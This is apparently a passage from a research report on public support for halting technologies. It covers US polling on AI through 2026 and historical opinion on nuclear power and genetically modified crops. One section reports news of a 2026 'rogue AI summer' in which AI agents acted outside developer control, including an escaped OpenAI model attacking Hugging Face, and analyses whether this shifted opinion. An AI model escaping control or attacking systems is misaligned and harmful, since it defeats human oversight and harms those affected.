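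Gallup's percentages are lower than Quinnipiac's partly because Gallup lets respondents say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, as 52% did in 2026. Much of Quinnipiac's 11-point rise may have come from people forming a view for the first time rather than from optimists becoming pessimists. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points, while the share who expected more good than harm fell by only 4, from 38% to 34%.

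Expectations about jobs worsened over the same period. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. YouGov (2026) found no significant change on a similar question between September 2025 and February 2026. Both results could be right if most of the shift happened before September 2025. Workers' fear for their own jobs had stayed flat until at least June 2025, so people can become more pessimistic about the labour market without becoming more afraid for their own jobs.

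Young adults have changed the most. Gallup found that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

Outside the United States, optimism and anxiety about AI have risen together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the share of people worldwide who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and that anxiety also increased. A change in worry about AI therefore does not necessarily mean an opposite change in how people view its benefits.

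Measures of worry also can't replace measures of policy preferences. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two surveys, conducted in February–March and June–July 2026, with 1,241 people answering both. In the full samples, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, which could be chance, while opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. Among people who answered both surveys, opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 16), so differences between the samples can't explain the increase.

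Opinion on local data centres changed that much in four months while general pessimism stayed about the same. Opposing a local data centre is not the same as wanting to halt AI, but opinion on a halt could change in the same way. Worry has not risen since 2023 by Pew's measure, but support for a halt may have risen or fallen.

### Who names AI as a cause of extinction?

The Observatory has repeated its open question about causes of human extinction since December 2022. It counts participants as aware of existential risk ("xrisk") from AI if AI is among the three events they list. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the results.

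| Survey | Named AI | Average rise per month since the previous survey (points) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 1.25 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 0.25 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 0.45 |
| August 2026 | 34% | 1.25 |

The post describes its method as rough, reports that some participants contradicted themselves or did not take the questions seriously, and doesn't treat the 34% as very meaningful by itself. It presents the rise in awareness as a firmer finding, and suggests more tentatively that awareness is now rising about as fast as it did after ChatGPT's release.

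With 300 people in each survey, chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 24% to 34% and certainly doesn't explain the rise from 7% to 34%. The evidence that the rise accelerated is weaker. The monthly rise was almost three times as large in 2026 as between April 2024 and December 2025, but with samples this small, the difference is not statistically significant.

The samples came from Prolific, whose users are not a random sample of the public, despite the post's title. This matters more for the level than for the trend, as long as Prolific's users have not changed. But frequent survey-takers may have seen other researchers' questions about AI risk, so awareness could have grown faster among them than in the country as a whole.

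Naming AI also doesn't mean expecting it to kill everyone, because participants must list three events even if they think all of them very unlikely. People who do expect extinction may not treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. About nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two.

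The Observatory's past studies found that people who name AI often support a government-mandated pause, as do some of those who don't. Growing awareness might therefore raise support for a halt. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people who name AI want a pause, compared with 30% of everyone else. When 12% of people named AI, total support would have been 0.12 × 60 + 0.88 × 30, or about 34%. With 34% naming it, support would be about 40%.

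So a near-tripling of awareness since April 2023 would add only 6 or 7 points to support for a pause. Even this estimate assumes that people who have become aware since then resemble those who thought of AI unprompted in 2023. The earlier group may have been unusually worried. Many people now know of the danger simply because it is in the news, and they could be less inclined to want a pause.

### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change opinion?

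In summer 2026, news organisations reported several cases of AI agents acting outside their developers' control, including an attack on Hugging Face by an escaped OpenAI model. The Observatory's post calls this period the "rogue AI summer" and suggests that the incidents and faster progress in AI may have caused the rise in awareness.

The timing fits only loosely, because the Observatory's last two surveys were eight months apart and all 10 points of the increase could have come before the first incident. During those months people also heard about more capable models, job losses and data centres. In Engagious' focus groups that summer, most participants had never heard of the Hugging Face incident. Focus groups are too small to establish how far the news had spread, but if few people knew about the incident, it can't have directly changed many minds.

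Quinnipiac asked its question about daily life both before and after the summer. The figure went from 55% in March to 53% in September, which its release describes as little changed. By September, company leaders had also called for a slowdown. If the incidents had made Americans much more negative about AI in general, we would expect the figure to have risen.

The incidents could still have had an effect. Someone may fear that an AI agent will escape human control and still find chatbots helpful at home, so a question about daily life could miss the change. The effect could also have faded. In the chatbot experiments, a little over a fifth of the effect remained after two months. At that rate, a five-point rise in July would have shrunk to about one point by late September, which is too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

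The evidence on regulation is slightly more suggestive of an increase. In Navigator Research's polling, the share who wanted more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. The share of Annenberg's respondents who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, but this could be chance. Annenberg's second survey ran from mid-June to 19 July, which may have been too early to capture most of the summer's news. Pew's latest survey ended even earlier, on 28 June.

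A survey that interviewed a new random sample every week would be much better at detecting the effect of an incident. If support for a halt jumped in the week of the news and not before, slow-moving causes such as the spread of AI at work would not explain it well. Researchers would still have to rule out other news from the same week. They would also need to ask about halting in the same words each time, which no pollster that asked before and after the summer appears to have done.

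### Does using AI make people less willing to halt it?

Personal use of AI grew quickly in 2025. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April to 42% in August and 38% in November, based on three surveys that asked the same question. The share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. At work, the share who never used it fell from 58% to 45% between April and November.

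The trend in 2026 is less clear. Annenberg found that the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between its two surveys, while near-daily use fell from 22% to 16%. Near-daily use fell most among adults under 30, from 25% to 14%, perhaps because the second survey ran during students' summer holidays. But it also fell among people over 65, so holidays can't be the whole explanation. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four adults used chatbots daily, but Pew changed its question about use that year, having previously asked it only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots.

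Use and worry both grew between spring 2025 and early 2026. More people also consider themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, 70% in 2026 compared with 64% in 2024, according to Gallup. Familiarity has evidently not been enough to reassure the public as a whole, and opinion of AI has worsened most among young adults, who have taken it up readily.

Within a single survey, however, people who use AI are much more positive about it. Annenberg grouped its June–July respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it once or a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

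| Opinion | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres nearby | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users of AI were 25 percentage points less likely than non-users to expect a negative impact, but only 8 points less likely to want more from the government and 4 points less likely to oppose data centres. The last two differences could be chance, as could any difference below about 9 points. Using AI seems to be much more closely linked to optimism than to opposition to restrictions.

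Other polls also show that people who use AI more often are more optimistic about it. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, and 27% expected a negative one. Together with the whole-sample results, these figures imply that about 14% of everyone else expected a positive effect and 56% a negative one. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 62% of people who had seen AI used but had never used it themselves expected mostly or entirely negative effects.

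None of these pollsters reported support for a halt separately for users and non-users. If it followed the same pattern as Annenberg's policy questions, the gap would be small. A small gap would also make sense because a halt to more powerful systems would leave people with the tools they already have. But heavy users may look forward to better tools, or may trust AI companies more.

A gap in opinion between users and non-users wouldn't prove that using AI changes people's minds. People who dislike AI avoid it, which would make non-users more negative even if use had no effect. Users and non-users also differ in age, occupation and politics. As more people start using AI, the makeup of both groups changes, which can make comparisons over time misleading.

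In a made-up group of 100 people, 9 of the 30 who use AI want a halt, as do 42 of the 70 who don't. Then 20 of the non-users, including 10 who want a halt, start using AI, and nobody changes their mind.

| | Users who want a halt | Non-users who want a halt | Everyone who wants a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 9 of 30 (30%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 51 of 100 |
| After | 19 of 50 (38%) | 32 of 50 (64%) | 51 of 100 |

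Support for a halt has risen in both groups but stayed the same overall. A journalist who saw only the first column might report that experience with AI was turning users against it.

Following the same people helps with this problem. Annenberg could compare respondents who started using AI between its two surveys with those who still didn't, although some may have started because they already viewed it more favourably. Only a randomised experiment could rule that out. Velez and colleagues gave every participant a chatbot, so their study can't show how using one affected people's views. Researchers could instead recruit non-users, give a random half free access and some training for a few months, then ask everyone to choose between a halt and regulation.

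## What happened to public support for halting nuclear power?

Pollsters have asked Americans about nuclear power for about half a century. Most favoured it in the mid-1970s, most opposed building more of it by the late 1980s, and most favour it again today. Three major accidents happened during that period, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. People in several countries also voted on whether to halt nuclear power.

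Halting nuclear power can mean building no new plants, temporarily or permanently, or it can mean a phase-out, which also closes existing plants. Pollsters have more often asked whether people favour nuclear energy in general or would accept a plant nearby. Someone can oppose a local plant and still want the country to build more elsewhere, so an answer to one of these questions can't be treated as an answer to another.

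### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 killed nobody but caused a national scare. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls from the following ten months. The best series came from the polling firm Harris, which repeatedly asked whether people favoured building more nuclear plants. Supporters led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, then disappeared when a presidential commission reported on the accident in late October. By January 1980 it was back to 12 points, still 14 points lower than before the accident.

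Gallup asked a question closer to a halt, which was whether nuclear plants should cut back operations until stricter regulations were in place. Agreement rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% just after the accident, then fell to 55% by 1980. Here too, a little more than half of the rise remained. That share isn't really comparable to the 14% left ten months after a chatbot conversation, because the accident stayed in the news and opposition had been growing before it happened.

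Most of the growth in opposition seems to have come before the Three Mile Island accident. Gallup found 45% of Americans against a nuclear plant in their area in June 1976 and 60% in April 1979, just after the accident. But Harris had already found 56% opposed in October 1978, five months before it, and when CBS News and the *New York Times* repeated the Harris question soon after the accident, the answers had hardly changed. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap, who reviewed three decades of American polls in 1994, also concluded that the accident reinforced a decline in support that had begun in the mid-1970s, according to *The Fukushima accident and public perceptions about nuclear power around the globe* (Bauer, Gylstorff and colleagues, 2018).

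Pollsters also asked about halting directly in 1979, and the results depended heavily on the wording.

| Position in national polls after Three Mile Island | Share |
|---|---|
| Approve a temporary moratorium on new plants until safety questions are answered | 67–75% |
| Disapprove of new licences even if the government insists on better safety standards | 21–26% |
| Approve closing all plants permanently and building no more | 15–20% |

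If the same people had answered the first two questions, at least 41% would have approved of a moratorium without objecting to new licences under better standards. That is close to the 42% of likely voters who chose an AI ban only when the alternative was no regulation. Most people in 1979 seem to have wanted assurance about safety and to have approved of whichever policy appeared to provide it.

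People weren't easily convinced that the technology itself was unsafe. In the week after the accident, 30% told Harris that nuclear plants were "not so safe", only 2 points more than in October 1978. In a poll of the Rocky Mountain states, 70% thought engineers could improve safety systems enough to prevent another such accident. Support for building more plants fell sharply while ratings of their safety hardly moved, so a measure of perceived risk would have missed most of the change in policy preferences.

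### Progress, runaway technology and the devil's bargain

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island was not America's first. One had occurred at the Fermi plant near Detroit in 1966, but it attracted little attention. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani used the contrast in a 1989 study of how American news magazines, television, cartoons and opinion columns had presented nuclear power since 1945. They sorted the coverage into "packages", each built around a central idea about what was at stake:

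- **Progress:** nuclear power is a step in technological development that society would be foolish to refuse.
- **Energy independence:** it frees the country from relying on foreign oil.
- **Public accountability:** the companies that run it put profit first and hide the dangers.
- **Not cost-effective:** it costs more than it is worth.
- **Runaway:** people have started something they can no longer control.
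- **Devil's bargain:** it provides real benefits now, at a terrible price later.

The progress theme had almost no competition in news coverage until around 1970. When the Fermi reactor failed, journalists had no familiar story in which a reactor accident counted against nuclear power as a whole, but by 1979 they had several. Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic (2018), summarising the study in *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima*, write that coverage moved from progress towards the runaway and public accountability themes.

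Three Mile Island fit more than one of these stories. Supporters of nuclear power could point out that nobody was hurt and the emergency systems worked, while opponents could say that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Resources gives this ambiguity as one reason the longer-term reaction was fairly mild.

Gamson and Modigliani did not claim that the media caused the shift in opinion. Journalists respond to the public as well as influencing it, and both were responding to the same protests, costs and accidents. Their study explains how the same kind of event could acquire a different meaning in 13 years, but because it isn't an experiment, it can't show how many people would have changed their minds if the coverage had stayed favourable.

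### After Chernobyl

Chernobyl was a far worse accident than Three Mile Island, and the American reaction lasted longer even though the accident happened abroad. Two months afterwards, 73% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area, and the share who wanted cutbacks until regulation improved had returned to 66%. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa describes the public as ambivalent after Three Mile Island and firmly opposed after Chernobyl. In March 1999, 60% still opposed building more plants and 26% favoured it.

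Opposing new plants did not mean wanting to end nuclear power, though. In an Associated Press poll taken around the same time, 45% supported using nuclear energy and only about a third opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Support had fallen by 10 points since 1989, but opposition had not risen because the former supporters had become unsure. Large majorities also kept telling pollsters that nuclear power would be an important future source of electricity. Rosa interprets this combination as pragmatism, with people refusing new plants for now but keeping the option open.

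Bauer and colleagues compared polls from about 60 countries over four decades. They calculated acceptance as the share in favour among people who gave an opinion. If 45% favour nuclear power, 30% oppose it and 25% don't know, acceptance is 45 ÷ (45 + 30), or 0.60. In the median country, acceptance fell by 0.11 after Three Mile Island, 0.33 after Chernobyl and 0.17 after Fukushima.

These figures are rough because each rests on a different set of countries, from 11 for the first accident to 32 for the last, and the database mixes questions about using nuclear power, expanding it and living near it. When Bauer and colleagues controlled for other differences between countries, their estimate for Fukushima dropped to about 0.09. The ranking of the accidents is still plausible. Across Europe, acceptance partly recovered after Chernobyl but did not return to its earlier level.

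### When voters decided

Referendums are better than polls at showing what people will do about halting a technology, because voters have usually heard both sides campaign and know the result may become policy.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| California, June 1976 | Proposition 15: bar new plants and cut output at existing ones unless they met strict conditions on safety and liability | 33% |
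| Sweden, March 1980 | Close all reactors within ten years (one of three options) | 39% |
| Switzerland, September 1984 | Build no more plants | 45% |
| Italy, November 1987 | Three questions on powers and payments that supported nuclear power | 72–81% |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | Ten-year moratorium on new plants | 55% |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 47% |
| Switzerland, May 2003 | Extend the moratorium by ten years | 42% |
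| Switzerland, May 2003 | Phase out nuclear power | 34% |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repeal rules that allowed new plants | 94% |

Switzerland comes closest to a natural experiment. Voters rejected a ban on new plants in 1984, two years before Chernobyl, then approved a ten-year moratorium in 1990 and refused to extend it in 2003. We would expect this pattern if the accident raised support for a halt for several years and the effect then wore off. But a moratorium is a weaker measure than a permanent ban, which could explain some of the 10-point rise in support between 1984 and 1990.

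Swiss voters twice decided on a moratorium and a phase-out on the same day, and both times the moratorium did 7 or 8 points better. The same electorate heard the same campaign, so the difference must come from the proposals themselves. In the American polls of 1979, the gap between a temporary moratorium and a permanent shutdown was much larger, at about 50 points. A pause that at least two-thirds of people endorse in a survey may do considerably worse after opponents have spent months arguing against it.

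Californians rejected Proposition 15 by two to one, but days before the vote the state legislature had passed milder laws that included part of it. One of these laws blocked new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Voters were therefore choosing between the stricter measure and the milder laws, not between a halt and no rules at all.

Sweden's referendum shows how much the options on a ballot can matter. The country voted a year after Three Mile Island, and *The Accident Heard Around the World*, published in Resources, reports that the accident had produced a sizeable increase in opposition there. All three options promised to end nuclear power eventually, so people who wanted to keep it indefinitely had nothing to vote for. The two milder options, which received 19% and 39%, let Sweden finish the reactors it was building and use them for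 their working lives. It would be accurate to report either that almost everyone who chose an option backed a phase-out or that 58% of voters backed completing more reactors. Parliament then set 2010 as the deadline for closing the last reactor, but later abandoned it.

The Italian majorities are less overwhelming than they look. The 1987 vote came 18 months after a nuclear accident, and the 2011 vote came three months after another. An Italian referendum of this kind counts only if at least half the electorate votes, so people who want to keep a law often do better by not voting. Turnout in 2011 was about 55%, so the 94% majority was roughly half of all eligible voters. None of the 1987 questions was about closing plants. One removed the national government's power to impose a site on an unwilling local authority, another ended payments to municipalities that accepted plants, and the third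 stopped the state electricity company from taking part in nuclear projects abroad. The government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and Italy's last reactors closed in 1990.

### The same people before and after Fukushima

People's own accounts of how much an accident changed their minds are unreliable. After Three Mile Island, 42% of Americans said the accident had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. But Bauer and colleagues compared similar answers about Fukushima with earlier polls and found that people overestimate how much their views have changed.

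Panel studies avoid this problem by questioning the same people before and after an event. Swiss researchers had several under way when the tsunami hit Fukushima in March 2011. Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed 790 people five months before the accident and again directly after. Acceptance of nuclear power fell, as did trust in the people responsible for it. Those who had trusted them most still tended to trust them most afterwards.

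Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, followed 463 people in German-speaking Switzerland through a third survey in October 2011. The average change was moderate, and people's answers correlated highly across the three surveys. Together, these results mean that most people stayed fairly close to where they had started. The correlation alone would not show this, because everyone could have become more negative by the same amount. The two papers probably draw on the same mail survey, so they are not independent evidence.

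The third study covers a longer period. For *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power*, Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller (2014) interviewed 561 people about 15 months before the accident and again 20 months after it. The supporters who had become opponents differed from the others in that they now saw fewer benefits in nuclear power. People also saw somewhat more risk in it after the accident, but this did not explain why those supporters had changed their minds.

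The Swiss government decided within months of the accident to phase out nuclear power, which may have persuaded people that the country could manage without it. People may also have turned against nuclear power for other reasons and then played down its benefits to keep their views consistent. Two interviews almost three years apart can't separate these explanations, but they make it doubtful that an accident changes minds simply by frightening people.

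The Swiss change was small on average but lasted. In a yearly survey of Swiss fears, average worry about radioactive contamination rose from 5.1 on a ten-point scale in 2010 to 5.7 in 2011, after staying between 4.9 and 5.3 since 2003. Kristiansen and colleagues found that opinion of nuclear energy became only slightly more positive between 2012 and 2014, although newspapers had resumed covering its benefits within a year of the accident.

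A modest shift can still decide a vote when opinion is evenly divided. In February 2011, a month before the accident, 51.2% of voters in the canton of Berne supported replacing an old nuclear plant with a new one, a result that a 2-point swing would have reversed. In 2017, 58% of Swiss voters approved an energy law that banned new plants. The law also subsidised renewable energy, so some supporters may have voted for it despite the ban. Six months earlier, voters had rejected a proposal to close each existing plant after 45 years, with 46% in favour.

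### Reluctant acceptance in Britain

British opinion moved the other way. Poortinga and Aoyagi (2013) compared British and Japanese surveys from before and after the Fukushima accident in *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures*. One question in the British surveys included two versions of a halt to nuclear power.

| What Britain should do | 2005 | Early 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
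| Increase the number of nuclear plants | 9% | 17% | 23% |
| Replace existing plants when they wear out | 34% | 29% | 21% |
| Use existing plants but not replace them | 34% | 33% | 21% |
| Shut all plants now | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| Don't know or none of these | 7% | 7% | 14% |

British support for ending nuclear power, at once or gradually, fell from 46% in 2010 to 32% five months after Fukushima. Some of that fall is probably due to a change in survey method. Interviewers visited people at home for the first two surveys, while the third was online, where it is easier to choose "don't know". But the table contains no evidence that the accident raised support for a halt.

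In Britain, politicians, the industry and some well-known environmentalists had presented nuclear power as an answer to climate change since the early 2000s. In all the surveys that asked, more than half of the public said they would accept new nuclear plants if these helped to tackle climate change. Yet only about a third had a favourable impression of nuclear power, so at least one person in six would accept new plants without liking them. Most people also agreed that the country should explore every other option first. Researchers called this attitude "reluctant acceptance". In 2008 some of them predicted that it would prove fragile if there was another major accident, but it survived Fukushima.

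The surveys are weaker evidence of a framing effect than they seem, because no one randomly assigned people to hear about climate change. The higher figure is the share who agreed with a statement that assumes nuclear power would help with climate change, while the lower one comes from asking people to rate several energy sources. Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which would produce part of the gap. Poortinga (2014) recounts in a talk that focus group participants in 2002 resisted a simple choice between nuclear power and climate change.

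The climate argument has not worked everywhere. In Japan, the share of people who would accept new nuclear plants to tackle climate change fell from just over 30% in 2007 to just over 20% in July 2011, and trust in nuclear regulation fell from 19% to 9%. The Japanese had suffered the accident themselves, after a series of smaller ones, and their politicians had not made the climate argument as explicitly. In the United States, large majorities told Gallup in 1990 and 1991 that they would favour nuclear energy if it reduced greenhouse gases and air pollution. But in a March 1999 poll reported by Rosa, 55% opposed and 42% favoured using it to deal with the pollution that causes climate change.

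### The American recovery

Since 1994 Gallup has asked Americans whether they favour nuclear energy as a source of electricity. Support was 57% that year, slipped until opinion was evenly divided in 2001, and reached a high of 62% in 2010. Supporters continued to outnumber opponents after Fukushima. The only majority against nuclear energy came in 2016, when 54% were opposed and 44% in favour, five years after the most recent major accident. Support was back at 61% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*

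Gallup suggests that support for nuclear power hit its low point in 2016 because oil and gas were cheap and plentiful, so people saw less need for a risky alternative. It also suggests that inflation after 2021 may have helped support recover. Neither explanation has been properly tested, but both fit the Swiss finding that people's views follow the benefits they see.

Support for building new plants has also recovered. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports a rise from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, with gains of about 15 points among both Republicans and Democrats. Of supporters, 40% said their main reason was that nuclear power is clean or low in carbon, while 44% of opponents mentioned safety. The gap between men and women was 30 points, larger than the gap between the parties.

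The latest polls also show growing support for nuclear power. In Gallup's March 2026 poll, 46% of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share in its five readings since 2013. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats wanted the government to encourage nuclear power, up from 42% and 32% in 2022.

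Local opposition has fallen more slowly. The last three rows of this table come from Gallup (2026), which offers four answers from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". In the earlier surveys, people said only whether they would be against a plant.

| Date | Against a nuclear plant in their area | Not against, or in favour |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | 45% | 42% |
| April 1979 | 60% | 33% |
| June 1986 | 73% | 23% |
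| March 2001 | 63% | 34% |
| March 2007 | 59% | 40% |
| March 2026 | 53% | 45% |

Forty years after Chernobyl, local opposition is still 8 points above its 1976 level, though that comparison is uncertain because the question's wording changed. Strong general opposition is much rarer. In 2025, 15% of Americans strongly opposed using nuclear energy, about the same as the 15 to 20% who wanted every plant closed after Three Mile Island. The questions differ, but a committed minority of about that size may have existed all along, with most of the change in opinion occurring among people with weaker views.

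### What makes an accident's effect last?

An accident usually raises support for a halt quickly, and part of the increase disappears within a year. The part that remains varies so much between countries that the accident itself can't be the main explanation. After Three Mile Island, opposition rose in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France. After Fukushima, there was a lasting rise in Germany and Switzerland, while the changes in Sweden, France and Britain were smaller or temporary, according to *Reconciling nuclear risk*, a study of British reactions.

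Direct exposure explains some of the variation. The risk researcher Ortwin Renn concluded that Chernobyl had a larger and longer-lasting effect on opinion where more radioactive fallout landed, and where more people had been indifferent to nuclear power beforehand. People with firm views are less likely to change them. A British study of reactions to Chernobyl found that supporters of nuclear power tended to blame conditions specific to that plant, while opponents took the accident as proof that the technology was unsafe and became more negative.

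A country's reaction to an earlier accident also seems to affect its reaction to a later one. Across 11 countries, Bauer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between the fall in acceptance after Chernobyl and the fall after Fukushima, 25 years later. They attribute this to cultural memory, the stock of images and stories through which a society interprets a new accident. With so few countries, Italy, which had the biggest fall both times, could have a large influence on the correlation. Their other results are less stable. In the widest set of countries, acceptance fell slightly less where it had been rising before Fukushima, but in two smaller sets it fell more in such countries.

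*The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports that even people whose acceptance of nuclear power fell sharply after Fukushima had regained much of it three years later. But opposition to a plant in their own city remained higher than before the accident.

The longest-lasting effects have been on law, because a ban stays in force until politicians or voters repeal it, even if public opinion drifts back. Italy has produced no nuclear power since 1990, and Giorgia Meloni's government approved a bill to prepare for its return only in 2025.

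Switzerland will vote in February 2027, almost 16 years after Fukushima, on whether to keep its ban on new nuclear plants. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that in June 2026 parliament backed a government proposal to allow new plants again. The government made the proposal in response to a popular initiative called "Stop blackouts", which its sponsors have since conditionally withdrawn, according to SRF's *«Blackout stoppen»*. Left-wing and centrist parties then collected more than 131,800 signatures to force the referendum, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026).

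## What happened to public support for halting genetically modified crops and food?

Two years after Swiss voters refused to extend their moratorium on nuclear power plants, they approved one on genetically modified (GM) crops, which is still in force. Scientists alter the genes of GM crops directly, for example to make them resist insects or survive a weedkiller. American farmers began planting them widely in the mid-1990s with little public argument. Within a few years, governments in the European Union had stopped approving new ones.

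A halt to GM crops can mean refusing to approve new varieties or banning farmers from growing them. Neither policy necessarily keeps GM food out of the shops, because a country can still import it. Pollsters have mostly asked instead whether people think GM food should be encouraged. Someone who says no may want a ban, or may just see no reason to promote it.

### Europe turns against GM food

Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, has the longest series. The table shows the share of people who agreed that GM food should be encouraged, leaving out those with no opinion, using figures from the Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010). The last row is a simple average of the 15 countries that belonged to the EU in 1996.

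| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66% | 58% | 61% | 53% | 35% |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 46% | 35% | 44% |
| France | 43% | 28% | 28% | 23% | 16% |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 40% | 22% | 22% |
| Greece | 49% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| Austria | 22% | 26% | 33% | 24% | 23% |
| Average of 15 countries | 50% | 39% | 42% | 32% | 28% |

Between about October 1998 and May 2004, the EU approved no new GM crops. This halt is called a de facto moratorium because no law imposed it. Several governments blocked approvals and announced in 1999 that they would continue to do so until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients.

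Average support fell by about 10 points between the 1996 and 1999 surveys. The moratorium started between the two, so they can't show whether public opinion or government policy changed first. The Commission's report links the public mood of the 1990s to a wider loss of confidence in regulators after mad cow disease and the use of contaminated blood.

Support for GM food fell by another 10 points between 2002 and 2005. If people had objected mainly because the rules were weak, support should have recovered once the EU had adopted stricter ones and resumed approvals. The resumption may have put GM food back in the news, or people may never have cared much about the details of the rules.

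In 2010, 23% of EU respondents agreed that GM food should be encouraged, 61% disagreed and 16% had no view. (These figures come from the report's chart. Its text gives 27% agreeing and 57% disagreeing, which are the chart's figures for 2005.) Supporters and opponents differed most over whether GM food was safe.

Support was generally lowest in countries that banned farmers from growing GM crops and highest where farmers grew them. The report suggests a link between public policy and private attitudes, and either could have influenced the other. In Germany, opinion seems to have changed first. Support there had already dropped to 22% by 2005. In 2009 the government banned the only GM maize that farmers could grow, and support was still 22% in 2010.

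The 2010 survey came closest to offering a choice between halting and regulating in its question about synthetic biology, a newer kind of genetic engineering in which scientists try to build organisms with new properties. Most respondents had never heard of it. Although Europeans were hostile to GM food, only 17% of respondents said, after reading a description of synthetic biology, that they would not approve of it under any circumstances. Another 21% would approve only under very special circumstances, 36% would approve if strict laws regulated it, and 3% would approve without special laws.

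### Opposition without much worry

People can oppose GM food without thinking about it often. Interviewers for the European Food Safety Authority's *Food Safety in the EU* (2025) showed 26,374 people a list of possible food concerns and asked which concerned them most. GM ingredients were not among the top five answers, which were pesticide residues (39%), drug residues in meat (36%), additives (35%), microplastics (33%) and food poisoning (32%).

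The list reminded people of dangers they might not have thought of themselves, so presumably fewer would name GM food unprompted. The list question and the 2010 question also measured different things and were asked 15 years apart, so the contrast doesn't show that opposition has fallen. It does suggest that many people rarely think about GM food but would still say no to it if a pollster asked.

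Americans noticed even less. By 2012, 88% of the country's maize and 93% of its soybeans were genetically engineered. In *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California’s Proposition 37*, McFadden and Lusk (2013) asked 1,003 Californians to estimate these shares. The average estimates were 48% for maize, 47% for soybeans and 45% for wheat, although American farmers grew no GM wheat commercially. The similarity of the three averages suggests that most people were guessing.

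Many Americans opposed GM food despite this ignorance. In a 2015 Pew Research Center report, 37% of American adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of scientists. When other researchers surveyed 501 Americans in December 2017, 91% expressed at least some opposition to GM food. But these opponents mostly kept eating it. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, students who believed GM food was dangerous still chose a product after noticing a label saying it contained GM food.

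The United States and Europe therefore differed more in how far GM crops and food had spread before people were polled than in what people told pollsters. By the time most Americans had a view, GM ingredients were already in much of the food supply, so a halt would have removed products they bought every week. European governments imposed their moratorium when farmers there grew hardly any GM crops.

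### Switzerland's five-year pause

The Swiss parliament passed a law in 2003 that allowed farmers to grow GM crops under certain conditions. Environmental, consumer and farming groups responded by proposing a five-year moratorium through a popular initiative, which goes to a national vote if enough citizens sign it. In November 2005, almost 56% of voters approved the moratorium, with a majority in all 26 cantons, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss back GMO moratorium and labour law*. Swiss popular initiatives rarely pass (Times Higher Education, 2005).

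If Swiss voters had rejected the moratorium, the 2003 law would still have regulated genetically modified crops. They therefore chose a temporary halt over regulation, which few respondents do in polls about AI.

But this halt affected them little, because no one in Switzerland had to stop growing a crop or buying a product. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, by the Swiss government's expert committee on biosafety (EFBS), explains that the moratorium covers only commercial cultivation. Scientists may still run field trials, and companies may still sell GM food and animal feed.

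Parliament has since extended the moratorium five times, first to 2013 and then to 2017, 2021, 2025 and 2030. The reasons have changed along the way:

- For the first extension, the government recalled the argument that a moratorium would give scientists time to fill gaps in their knowledge, as the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture* describes.
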